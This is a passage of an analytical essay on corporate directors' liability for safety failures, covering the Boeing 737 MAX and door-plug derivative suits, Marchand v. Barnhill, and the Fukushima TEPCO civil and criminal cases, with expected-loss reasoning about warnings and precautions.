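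The rule also depends on what legislatures prohibit, and companies can influence that. Between 2014 and 2016 AmerisourceBergen spent $3.8 million lobbying Congress for a law that restricted the DEA's power to suspend a distributor immediately. The agency's chief administrative law judge wrote that if Congress had wanted to eliminate that power completely, it could hardly have found a more effective way. The law left the duty to report suspicious orders in place, so it did not protect the directors from this suit. But *Massey* expressly allows directors to lobby against laws they dislike, so a company can persuade a legislature to repeal a safety rule and then lawfully do what would previously have made its directors disloyal.

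## What the directors knew: warnings, near misses and safety reporting

AmerisourceBergen's shareholders listed more than 70 warnings in their complaint. But before many disasters, directors hear no warnings because nobody is required to report to them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that such ignorance can itself be a sign of bad faith.

### An ice cream company without food-safety reports

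Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections, and three customers died. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety. Zurn (2021), in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, lists the facts that allowed the Supreme Court to infer bad faith:

- The board had no committee that dealt with food safety.
- No rule or routine required managers to tell the board about food-safety risks.
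- The board had no schedule for considering those risks, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of them.
- Managers received warnings in the period before the deaths, but the minutes gave no sign that the board heard about them.
- Managers gave the board some good news about food safety but withheld important reports that painted a very different picture.

Directors have wide freedom to design a reporting system that suits their company, but they have to try to set one up. The court described food safety as "essential and mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. If directors leave such a risk entirely to managers, a judge can infer that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The company's nominal compliance with food regulations did not help the directors, because such routine rules rarely cover what a board must do.

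Later Chancery rulings hold that a board must oversee the business more rigorously when outside regulations govern a mission-critical part of it. The law is less settled on what a board must do about a central danger that no regulation covers.

### What Boeing's board did not ask

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly forced the plane's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the position of the MAX's larger engines made the plane tend to tilt upwards. The software relied on a single external sensor that was prone to failure. Boeing had found that a malfunction could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed that pilots would respond within four.

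The two public pension funds that led the derivative suit obtained over 630,000 pages of company records before suing. When those records contained nothing in the directors' favour on a point, Zurn inferred that no such evidence existed, which counted against the board.

None of the Boeing board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. When the board approved the plane in 2011, no director asked whether larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. In 2018 a manager at the factory wrote of being "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Some complaints like this reached senior managers, but none reached the board.

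#### After the first crash

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman, waited a week before telling the board about the first crash. In a half-page email, he wrote that Boeing believed the fleet was safe, but he did not mention MCAS. On 12 November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system from airlines and pilots. A director forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg, who told the board that the article was false.

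The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had meanwhile estimated that the existing fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed MCAS. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own assessment. Managers did not brief the board on this danger.

The directors first met about the crash 25 days after it happened, on a call that Muilenburg described as optional. In their notes for the call, managers explained MCAS and a planned software update, but denied that Boeing had intentionally withheld anything. At its two-day December meeting, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In late February, two weeks before the second plane crashed, it decided to delay any investigation of its own, probably until the regulators had finished theirs.

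#### Why the claim survived

Zurn found the facts "remarkably similar" to those in *Marchand*. The directors pointed out that the audit committee dealt with risk in general, that presentations called safety an "enduring value", and that the board had followed the plane's progress towards FAA certification. She thought the board had followed certification to learn about production dates and revenue. Managers told the board about safety only at their own discretion.

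She also agreed that the first crash was a red flag. The directors could learn of the crash from the news, without a reporting system, and they had accepted Muilenburg's assurances without testing them. She did not need to decide this point, because the lack of any reporting system was enough for the claim to proceed.

Zurn relied on an email from one director, Arthur Collins, as direct evidence that the directors knew they were falling short. Collins sent it five days after the second crash and proposed devoting a board meeting to quality. He also recalled that the board of Medtronic, a medical device company, began every meeting with product safety. He and another Boeing director, David Calhoun, had both served on that board. Calhoun later falsely told newspapers that Boeing's board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane.

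An email about lessons learned is weak evidence of what its author knew before the accidents. The Medtronic comparison is better evidence, because it shows that two directors had already seen how a board could oversee safety. For the other directors, Zurn's inference depended mainly on the board's lack of a system for overseeing safety, as in *Marchand*.

She dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not explained why the board could not judge it impartially. The board therefore kept control of a claim against people who knew more about the plane's defects than most directors did. She also let stand the board's decision to allow Muilenburg to retire with about $38.6 million in unvested share awards.

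The directors then asked Zurn to clarify her opinion, stressing in the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification* that she had ruled early and on a partial record. The parties agreed to settle in November 2021, before any trial. Boeing received $237.5 million, about 1% of the more than $22.5 billion it estimated the crashes had cost it by 2020. The settlement also required regular safety reports to the board, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and different people as chief executive and chair.

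### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet, soon after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely.

The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. Boeing workers removed the bolts to open the plug so the rivets could be repaired, and did not put them back. None of them had experience with door plugs, and they did not record the removal or carry out a quality inspection. A later FAA audit found 97 alleged breaches of the agency's requirements, and federal accident investigators blamed "systemic nonconformance issues".

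Three public pension funds sued. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described their theory that a company should face stiffer liability if it fails again after promising reforms. Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit on 13 August in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

By the time of the blowout, the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. It had a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers regularly reported on safety risks, recent incidents, repairs, and the programme for employees to raise concerns.

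The shareholders used these reports to compile 95 pages of alleged red flags. The reports described an inexperienced workforce, defective parts from suppliers, debris left inside aircraft, repairs and work done out of sequence, poor control of tools and parts, retaliation against employees, and bad record-keeping.

Zurn thought the shareholders were turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She refused to hold directors liable for doing what the oversight duty requires.

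### What counts as a red flag

Zurn took her tests for a red flag from earlier decisions. The warning must reach the directors and show that the company is breaking the law or heading for a corporate trauma, so clearly that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must also imply misconduct similar enough to the cause of the later harm that a court can blame the harm on the board's inaction.

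Applied to Boeing's reports, these tests excluded each group of warnings for a different reason:

- **Inexperienced workers and frequent repairs.** Zurn classed these as business risks rather than signs of law-breaking. A report on a general risk may simply show that the reporting system works.
- **Missing records of removed parts.** The board's compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned FAA investigation letters and notices of formal action. The shareholders did not show that the directors knew what these were about.
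- **False stamps.** Workers stamp a record to certify that they have completed a step. The 2023 report said the rate of incorrect stamping had stayed level since 2021, without meaningful improvement. It also described extensive training and other remedies, so Zurn saw a problem that managers were handling.
- **Debris, unapproved parts, poor tool control and alleged retaliation.** Nothing in the complaint showed that these had contributed to the blowout.

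The second of these rulings is the most troubling. The board knew that the FAA had taken formal action against Boeing, and a director could have asked why. But because the reports were vague, the directors had a defence that they would have lost if the reports had been detailed. Before the blowout, the directors had also heard about inexperienced workers, defective fuselages that needed repairs, and unreliable records, which together nearly describe how the bolts went missing.

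Chancellor McCormick, also of the Court of Chancery, was more willing to add warnings together in *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), a case about Regions Bank. She held that several warnings could form a red flag even if none was strong enough alone. She also inferred bad faith from the board's year-and-a-half delay in ending an illegal practice. Yim, Cohen and colleagues contrast the two rulings in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* and think Zurn took the narrower view.

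They also note that the bank's directors had deliberately delayed so that the bank could plan how to replace the revenue it would lose, whereas Boeing's shareholders had no comparable evidence against its directors. Adding the warnings together might therefore not have saved the shareholders' case.

#### Safety risks and legal violations

Zurn quoted an earlier ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white". A judge looking back can rarely tell whether directors weighed a business risk correctly, whereas a statute or regulation sets out what the company must do. She also cited a 2022 decision in which the judge knew of no Delaware case imposing oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but could imagine an extreme case in which a court might impose it.

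This distinction also defeated the shareholders' other argument, a Massey claim that the board had approved production schedules Boeing could not meet safely or legally. The shareholders did not allege that the schedules themselves broke any law. According to their own complaint, Boeing had postponed its target of 38 planes a month from the end of 2022 to mid-2023. Zurn treated this as evidence of good-faith planning.

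Business risk and legal risk can be hard to separate in a factory. An inexperienced worker under pressure to finish is a business risk, but becomes a legal problem if the worker stamps a step as complete when nobody has done it. The legal authorities are not entirely consistent either. Zurn's definition of a red flag includes a warning that the company is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which need not involve illegality. Yet she also cited a decision under which the risks that directors ignored must be obvious legal violations. It is uncertain whether a clear warning of a lawful but ruinous danger would be enough to support a claim against directors.

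#### After the ruling

Zurn dismissed the case with prejudice, so the shareholders cannot file the same claims again. It is unclear whether they appealed. AirlineGeeks' *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over 737 MAX Door Plug Blowout* said it was "not immediately clear" whether they could appeal, and Yim and colleagues mention no appeal in their September account.

Investors had also sued in federal court, alleging that Boeing overstated its commitment to safety. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not proceed as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). The pension funds had brought a separate derivative suit in federal court, and in December 2024 a judge refused to dismiss their claims over misleading statements about safety oversight. Zurn held that that decision did not help the funds in Delaware, because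 misleading investors about oversight is a different wrong from neglecting it.

### The two Boeing rulings compared

The table compares the facts in Zurn's two opinions, as the shareholders alleged them and the company's records showed them.

| | 737 MAX crashes (2021 ruling) | Door-plug blowout (2026 ruling) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | 346 deaths | Eight minor injuries |
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None until after both crashes | Independent experts, who met at least 23 times in two and a half years |
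| Safety at board meetings | No regular discussion | Discussed at every meeting |
| Managers' reports | Sent when managers chose, and mostly reassuring | Regular, and included bad news |
| Employees' safety complaints | No route to the board | Regular updates on the complaints programme |
| Closest earlier warning | A crash caused by the same software | FAA notices whose subject the board did not know |
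| Response to known problems | Accepted assurances and postponed an investigation | Received regular updates on managers' remedies |
| First board-level meeting afterwards | Optional call 25 days after the first crash | Safety committee met within a day |
| Result | Claim against directors survived, then settled for $237.5 million | Dismissed |

Whether there was a reporting system made the biggest difference. The lack of one was enough to let the claim proceed in 2021. Because one existed in 2026, the shareholders had to find a particular warning that the board had ignored in bad faith, and they could not.

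The minor injuries probably mattered less. Yim and colleagues mention them as one way to distinguish the case from claims that survived, but none of Zurn's tests depends on the number of casualties. The directors would have received the same reports beforehand even if the blowout had killed everyone on board.

In Zurn's account, the earlier crashes mattered mainly because they had led to the reforms that now protected the board. They did not count against the directors as the "repeat offender" theory proposed. Crashes caused by software would also have been a poor warning about missing bolts. The blowout would be a much closer warning if another panel came off because workers had failed to replace its bolts.

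### Does the doctrine reward paperwork?

Both rulings gave boards a strong reason to keep good records. After the first, Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) suggested that keeping records of oversight that the company could show shareholders was "perhaps even more important for litigation purposes" than the oversight itself. After the second, Wachtell Lipton (2026) called an "appropriately documented" good-faith effort a "bulwark" against liability. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who represented Boeing and its directors, also recommend detailed records.

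A board could follow this advice and still oversee an unsafe factory. Boeing's files described training, root-cause analysis and better data about false stamps, but the problem did not improve. As with Duke Energy's presentations, the files alone could not show whether the effort was sincere.

In the directors' defence, punishing them for what their reports contain would encourage them to ask for fewer reports, which would recreate the ignorance that *Marchand* condemned. A reporting system can also change what a board does. Boeing's safety committee met within a day of the blowout and sent some of its members to the factory less than two weeks later. After the first MAX crash, the board had waited more than three weeks to hold a call, and attendance was optional.

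Records do not always protect a board. In 2021 Zurn gave no weight to slides with safety slogans. AmerisourceBergen's directors could not rely on the number of meetings they had held. Regions Bank's directors responded to warnings, but their reason for delay counted against them.

The criticism is still partly right. Under the doctrine, courts judge whether directors made an honest effort, not whether it worked. That is a sensible limit on liability for disloyalty, but it means that the dismissal of a suit is poor evidence that the company's products are safe. Regulators can check whether the factory meets its legal requirements without proving what any director was thinking.

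### Warnings before a new kind of disaster

The similarity test is also hard to meet before a first accident. Until the first MAX crash, no accident had shown Boeing's board what MCAS could do. The shareholders' red-flag claim covered only the period between the two crashes, when the board had an almost perfect warning in the first crash, which had killed 189 people. For the earlier period, they relied on the lack of a reporting system. If Boeing had had a good system that missed MCAS, the shareholders would probably have had no oversight claim over the first crash.

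A warning doesn't have to come from a similar accident to count as similar. The test compares the misconduct that the warning implies with the misconduct that caused the harm. Before anyone had died, Boeing's analysis of slow pilot reactions described how a disaster could happen. If directors had read it and done nothing, shareholders could have argued that it was a red flag. An AI safety evaluation could also be a red flag if it showed how a model might cause a particular kind of harm.

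The test also stops shareholders from recovering a loss that the directors' neglect did not cause. A board that ignores reports of debris may be behaving badly, but better debris control would not have led workers to reinstall the door plug's bolts.

The other justification is that a warning may look obvious only in hindsight. Suppose a board receives 300 equally serious warnings in three years, and an accident follows one of them. A lawyer can then put that warning on the first page of a complaint, but before the accident it looked like the other 299, and the board could not have stopped production for each one. Boeing had more than 150,000 employees, so its directors were bound to hear about many problems. Zurn agreed with the directors' lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Larkin, Bookout and Bannon similarly observe in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark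 Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that Delaware judges do not assume a headline-making disaster was the board's fault.

This argument is persuasive about routine reports, but less so when one warning stands out before the disaster. If 299 reports concern delays and minor defects and one describes how hundreds of people could die, directors can tell the difference without hindsight. They may still doubt that such a disaster will happen, especially if it has never happened before and experts disagree. Fukushima's directors had such a warning, a calculation that a tsunami far higher than the plant was built to withstand could reach it.

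## Foreseeing a disaster that has not happened before: the Fukushima case

In March 2008, engineers at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received a calculation showing that a tsunami up to 15.7 metres high could reach the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where four of the six reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level. The calculation relied on a forecast that seismologists disagreed about, so TEPCO asked for more research. That work was still unfinished when a tsunami flooded the plant on 11 March 2011.

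Shareholders brought a derivative suit, and in 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, about $97 billion. The Tokyo High Court cancelled the whole award in 2025. Both courts accepted that the engineers had warned management, but they disagreed about how strong a warning has to be before directors must act on it.

### The duty of care in Japan

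Japanese directors owe their company the care of a good manager and must compensate it for losses that their negligence causes. This duty is closer to the one in section 174 of the English Act than to Delaware's oversight duty, because shareholders suing in Japan don't have to prove bad faith.

Japanese courts give directors room to make business decisions. The Supreme Court held in 2010 that directors are in breach only if the process or content of a decision was markedly unreasonable. Damages awards against directors are rare. Toyo Keizai Online's *【重大な過失】破綻のユニゾ元社長に東京地裁が30億円賠償命令* (August 2026) described a Tokyo District Court ruling against the former president of Unizo Holdings, a bankrupt property company, as exceptional. The court found gross negligence in his plan for a debt-financed buyout and ordered him to pay the company about 3 billion yen.

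A derivative suit is easier to start in Japan than in England or Delaware. Shareholders ask the company's auditors to sue and can bring the suit themselves if the auditors do nothing for 60 days. They don't need a judge's permission or proof that the board is biased. TEPCO's shareholders made their request in November 2011 and sued in March 2012, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, an account by the anti-nuclear group CNIC.

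Evidence is harder to get in Japan, which has no equivalent of American discovery. The law professor Yoichiro Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, explains that the TEPCO shareholders overcame this only because so many facts about the disaster were already public. He also notes that they belonged to a movement that had proposed anti-nuclear resolutions at TEPCO's meetings since an accident in 1989. That history might have led an English judge to doubt their good faith, as Trower doubted ClientEarth's.

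### A forecast for a place with no precedent

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body, published a long-term assessment of earthquakes along the Japan Trench, off the country's Pacific coast. It covered "tsunami earthquakes", which produce much larger waves than their shaking would suggest. The Headquarters counted three in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. None had occurred off Fukushima, but the tectonic plates meet in a similar way along the whole trench, so the Headquarters concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along it.

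Japan's 2002 Long-Term Evaluation used the historical average to calculate the probability of a large tsunami earthquake along the Japan Trench. Three earthquakes in 400 years is a rate of 0.0075 a year. If the risk is the same every year, the probability of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−0.0075 × 30), or about 20%. For a single stretch of about 200 kilometres, such as the sea off Fukushima, the estimate was about 6%.

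The forecast had well-informed critics from the start. According to the High Court's judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, the Cabinet Office's disaster staff would have preferred not to publish the forecast at all. They feared that it was too weakly supported to justify large investments, and they had a warning about the limited data added to the preface. In 2003 the headquarters graded the reliability of its own forecasts from A to D. It gave this one an A for the size of the earthquake but a C, meaning "somewhat low", for both location and probability. The national disaster council and the prefectures of Fukushima and Ibaraki did not include an earthquake off Fukushima in their tsunami planning.

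Other experts took the forecast seriously. In 2004 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers asked six seismologists to divide their confidence between two theories. On average they gave 60% to the theory that tsunami earthquakes could occur anywhere along the trench and 40% to the theory that they would strike only where they had before. A survey of eight seismologists in 2008 added a middle option, that earthquakes in the south would be weaker. The seismologists gave the most weight, 39%, to the theory that earthquakes there could be just as strong.

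### From 15.7 metres to further study

In 2006 the nuclear regulator told power companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO's civil engineers expected the reviewers, one of whom strongly supported the 2002 forecast, to insist on using it. The company therefore commissioned a calculation that modelled the 1896 earthquake as if it had struck off Fukushima. In the worst case, water would rise 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site and flood the reactor buildings.

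On 10 June 2008 the engineers briefed Sakae Muto, a director and the deputy head of the nuclear division, for more than an hour and a half. The figure astonished him and managers from other departments. Keeping the water out with a wall alone would require one about 10 metres high, on ground already 10 metres above the sea. The engineers told him that there was no clear evidence for the forecast but that they could not rule it out scientifically. Their papers also included a provisional estimate, made with a method still under development, that a tsunami would reach the higher ground at Unit 6 once in 100,000 to a million years.

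That summer Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, which would take about three years. TEPCO would then build whatever defences the results required. Its engineers explained the plan to other nuclear operators and to several academics. None opposed it, though one professor warned that TEPCO would need positive evidence to disregard the forecast. In an internal meeting at another operator, Japan Atomic Power, someone asked whether it was all right to postpone the matter like this. In December 2008 that company began work on an embankment and waterproof doors at its plant.

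At a meeting on earthquake safety in February 2009, a manager mentioned to TEPCO's chairman and president that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. Nobody asked him who these people were or why they thought so.

By March 2011 TEPCO had built nothing to protect the reactors from a wave higher than the ground they stood on, which was 10 metres above sea level. The tsunami flooded the buildings and cut off all alternating-current power and most direct-current power at Units 1 to 4. The three reactors that had been running lost their cooling and melted down. About 154,000 people had to leave their homes, according to Fortune.

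### Why the District Court held the executives liable

Judge Yoshihide Asakura's court ruled for the shareholders on 13 July 2022, the first time a court had held TEPCO's former managers liable for the accident (Johnston 2022, *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company*).

The court thought the forecast was reliable enough to require action because leading seismologists had produced it through a government body set up for that purpose. It also held directors of a nuclear company to a higher standard of care than directors of an ordinary business, because a nuclear accident "could lead to the collapse of our nation" (quoted in the Asahi's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022).

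The judges found it markedly unreasonable for TEPCO to leave the plant unprotected while it waited for the expert advice Muto had requested, though they did not object to the request itself. Because of that finding, they did not apply the usual deference to directors.

They also identified a precaution that TEPCO could have taken in the meantime, which was to make the main buildings and the rooms with critical equipment watertight. The shareholders said this would take about two years. A seawall would have taken much longer. The court found it highly probable that making the buildings and rooms watertight would have prevented the disaster. A fifth director, Akio Komori, was not held liable. He had also breached his duty, but only from about July 2010, and work ordered then would probably have been finished too late.

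The award consisted of 7.0834 trillion yen for compensating victims, 4.6226 trillion for decontamination and waste storage, and 1.615 trillion for decommissioning the reactors and treating contaminated water. TEPCO would have recovered only a tiny fraction of this from the four men, whose assets were far smaller.

The court's finding that the precaution would have worked was open to doubt. In June 2022, less than a month before the judgment, the Supreme Court had refused to hold the Japanese state liable for failing to make TEPCO build defences. It thought the accident might well have happened anyway, because the real tsunami was much larger than the one TEPCO's engineers had calculated and came from a different direction. Lower courts still follow that decision, and Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports the most recent example. The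 doubt is strongest for a seawall designed for the calculated wave. A watertight room would have given some protection against water from any direction, though its doors might not have withstood the force.

### Why the High Court reversed the ruling

On 6 June 2025 Judge Toshikazu Kino and two colleagues rejected the entire claim, which the shareholders had by then increased to 23.4 trillion yen. They first held, in the shareholders' favour, that the directors could be liable without having foreseen a wave as large as the one in 2011, because any tsunami that rose above the plant's 10-metre ground level could have cut off the power and led to a meltdown.

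The rest of the reasoning favoured the directors:

1. Directors have a duty to protect the plant from a tsunami only if they can foresee it clearly enough to know that they must act.
2. If they can foresee it that clearly, it might come at any time, including while workers are still building the defences.
3. Nobody can accept the risk of a meltdown during that period, so the directors would have to shut the plant down first.
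4. The warning must therefore be strong enough to justify a shutdown, even to people whose main concern is the electricity supply.
5. The 2002 forecast was not strong enough.

A shutdown would have been drastic. The same calculation showed flooding at TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, so both would have had to close. Together they supplied about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's region. Fuel cost 0.4 to 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour at a nuclear plant and 6.9 to 11.2 yen at a fossil-fuel plant. National policy also favoured nuclear power.

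The judges weighed this against the forecast's C grades, the division among experts, and the public bodies that had not used it. The regulator had known of the forecast since 2002 and had accepted TEPCO's proposal to deal with it through research. Even the engineers who recommended defences did not think a large tsunami was imminent. They recommended them to pass the regulator's review. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court did not consider the predictions "pressing data" requiring immediate action. The judges concluded that Muto's decision to check the forecast first was not unreasonable.

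The judges rejected watertight rooms as an alternative because the tsunami could have arrived before the work was finished, and because nuclear operators before 2011 normally tried to keep water off the site altogether, using watertight doors only as a supplement. The judges did not believe that anyone facing a wave several metres above the ground would have relied on doors alone. Japan Atomic Power had installed some watertight doors, but the judges considered that work inadequate and noted that it did not show the company expected such a wave.

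The second reason is better than the first. If no competent operator would have chosen the precaution at the time, it is hard to call the directors negligent for not choosing it. But it is doubtful that a duty to add protection implies a duty to shut down until the protection is in place. A shipowner who learns that a ship has too few lifeboats may reasonably order more without keeping it in port until they arrive. A warning can be too weak to justify closing two power plants and still strong enough to justify a cheaper precaution. The court asked only whether the forecast justified a shutdown, so the shareholders had to prove much more than the District Court had required.

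#### An objection about uncertain forecasts

The shareholders' lead lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, predicted that the decision would make nuclear companies complacent. "No major earthquake has ever been accurately predicted in advance," he told reporters, as quoted in AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). If directors can wait for a precise forecast before acting, no one will ever be liable for ignoring an earthquake warning. Hamabe also thinks the High Court's approach is the more dangerous of the two, because directors may learn from it that they will never have to answer for delay.

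The judges accepted this concern only for the future. They thought courts should now require less specific foresight from directors of nuclear companies and hold them to a stricter duty than before 2011, because the historical record is short and science is unlikely to make tsunami forecasts much more precise. Both points were just as true in 2008. On this approach, only the directors of the first company to suffer a new kind of disaster can rely on the lack of a precedent.

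Judging people by a standard that nobody applied at the time risks hindsight bias. The judges thought the severity of a nuclear accident could not justify liability without fault. Japanese law does impose liability without fault for nuclear damage, but on the company that runs the plant, not on its directors.

JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* contrasts the decision with a 2012 parliamentary inquiry that called the accident a "manmade disaster". The two conclusions are compatible because the inquiry blamed organisations and the way the government regulated them, while the court had to decide whether four individuals should pay.

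The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, and no ruling was known as of December 2026. Tsunehisa Katsumata, the chairman at the time of the accident, died in 2024. One of his children has replaced him as a defendant and is liable only up to the value of his estate.

### The criminal case

Three of the directors, Katsumata, Muto and former vice-president Ichiro Takekuro, also faced criminal charges of professional negligence. The charges concerned 44 hospital patients who died during the evacuation and people injured in the explosions at the plant. Prosecutors had declined to bring the case, but a citizens' panel twice voted for prosecution, so court-appointed lawyers brought it.

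The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* describes the High Court's ruling as at odds with the previous year's civil award. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro. It held that the 2002 forecast would not have made people recognise, in Hamabe's translation, a "realistic possibility of a giant tsunami".

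An acquittal does not settle a civil claim, because a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court in Japan requires a high degree of probability. The charges also concerned deaths and injuries rather than TEPCO's financial loss. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, the criminal-law scholar Masahide Maeda (2025) argues that the Supreme Court's decision follows naturally from its earlier cases on criminal negligence. He explains that judges consider both whether the defendants could foresee the harm and whether they had to prevent it, taking into account how valuable the dangerous activity is.

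The criminal court asked whether the directors could foresee the tsunami clearly enough to be obliged to stop the reactors. Three months after the Supreme Court's decision, the civil High Court adopted a similar test, so the lower civil standard of proof could no longer help the shareholders much.

### Likelihood multiplied by severity

A court could require directors to act whenever a danger is likely enough, regardless of the size of the harm. Or it could require them to act when protection would cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The American judge Learned Hand proposed the second rule for negligence cases in 1947.

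Suppose a company faces two dangers. One is a pump failure, which has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost 1 billion yen. The other is a meltdown caused by a flood, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cost 13.3 trillion yen. If the law required precautions only against dangers with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, the directors would have to protect the pump but could ignore the flood. Yet the expected loss from the flood is 1.33 billion yen a year, about thirteen times the 100 million yen expected from the pump.

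The evidence in the TEPCO case gives several possible probabilities. The table multiplies each by the damages the District Court awarded, assuming each event would cause the whole loss.

| Event and source of the estimate | Probability per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wave of 10 metres at Unit 4, from a 2004 analysis for TEPCO | Just under 1 in 100,000 | About 0.13 billion yen |
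| The same wave, from a later analysis that TEPCO received after the accident | Just under 1 in 10,000 | About 1.3 billion yen |
| Tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, from the 2002 forecast | About 1 in 500 | About 27 billion yen |

The last figure is too high, because many such earthquakes would not send a wave over the 10-metre ground. On the middle figure, watertight rooms that were certain to prevent the loss would be worth up to 1.3 billion yen a year.

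A shutdown would have been much harder to justify. The two plants generated about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and replacing that output with fossil fuels would have cost at least 6.3 yen more per kilowatt-hour, or over 400 billion yen a year. That expense would be justified only if the annual probability of a 13.3 trillion yen loss were at least about 1 in 32. So the High Court could be right that the forecast did not justify a shutdown, even under a rule that takes full account of severity. The same rule could still require a cheaper precaution at a probability hundreds of times lower, so how strong a warning must be depends partly on what the directors would have to do about it.

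Directors can also use multiplication to deal better with disagreement among experts. If they think there is a 40% chance that a frightening theory is correct, they should count 40% of the expected loss it implies, rather than ignore it until the experts agree. Disagreement then reduces the amount worth spending on protection, but not to zero. TEPCO's consultants did something similar in both analyses by giving each theory a weight. In the 2004 analysis, they gave equal weight to the theories that tsunami earthquakes could and could not occur off Fukushima.

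The method has a serious weakness, because the probabilities in the table differ by a factor of about 200. Directors could choose the estimate that suited them, and a judge would have trouble showing that the choice was unreasonable. Conversely, if the possible loss is large enough, even a baseless prediction can appear to justify enormous spending, so a court needs some minimum of evidence before it multiplies the probability by the loss. The 2002 forecast probably met a modest minimum, since it came from an official body, used a known physical mechanism, and had substantial support among seismologists. Estimates of the risk from advanced AI would be harder to judge, because there is no 400-year record of past events to count.

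TEPCO's engineers had a rare kind of warning, one that described almost exactly how the disaster would happen. It would easily have met the similarity test that Boeing's shareholders failed. A Delaware court might still have dismissed the suit, because directors who ask experts to check a disputed forecast can plausibly say they acted in good faith. An English court might be more receptive, but Trower counted the lack of an agreed method against ClientEarth. A higher court has reversed the only judgment in favour of TEPCO's shareholders, so for now that judgment has little authority even in Japan.

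## What a court can order before a disaster and after it

Even if Japan's Supreme Court restores the 13.3 trillion yen award against TEPCO's former executives, the money will not undo the meltdown. ClientEarth sued Shell's directors while it thought the company could still change its plans. But a claimant who sues in time to prevent harm has to ask a judge to control what the company does next, and Trower, the judge in the Shell case, was unwilling to do that.

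### The orders ClientEarth wanted

According to Trower, ClientEarth wanted a declaration (a formal statement by the court that the directors had breached their duties) and a mandatory injunction (an order to do something). It did not ask for damages. The injunction would have required the directors to adopt and carry out a climate strategy that complied with their statutory duties, and to comply with the Dutch court's order immediately.

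People who disobey an injunction can go to prison for contempt of court, so they need to know what they have to do. English judges also refuse to make orders that would need constant supervision. Trower relied on a 1997 House of Lords decision about a supermarket company that closed a shop after promising its landlord to keep it open. The Lords left the landlord to claim damages, because an order to keep trading could have led to endless arguments about whether the company was running the shop properly.

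The injunction ClientEarth sought was much vaguer than an order to keep a shop open. It would in effect have told the directors to obey the *Companies Act*. If Shell had produced a new strategy and ClientEarth had objected to it too, a judge would have had to decide again whether a reasonable board could have adopted it. Trower thought such disputes could disrupt Shell's business so badly that they would harm the company the claim was supposed to help.

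ClientEarth replied that the court could decide the terms of an injunction after a trial, once it knew which duties the directors had breached. Trower disagreed, holding that a claimant who sues to make a company run its business differently must state the terms of the order from the outset, precisely enough for a court to supervise it. He added that writing out the order may show how far it would interfere with honest business decisions.

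This left ClientEarth with no good option. It had said it was not proposing a particular strategy, because choosing one is the directors' job. A judge could have supervised an order forbidding new gas fields, but by asking for one ClientEarth would have been choosing the strategy itself. Its reply still has some merit, because judges often settle the wording of an injunction after deciding what went wrong. The problem is also smaller when a claimant objects to one particular act. For example, an order not to release a product before it passes a named test is clear and leaves the rest of the business to the board.

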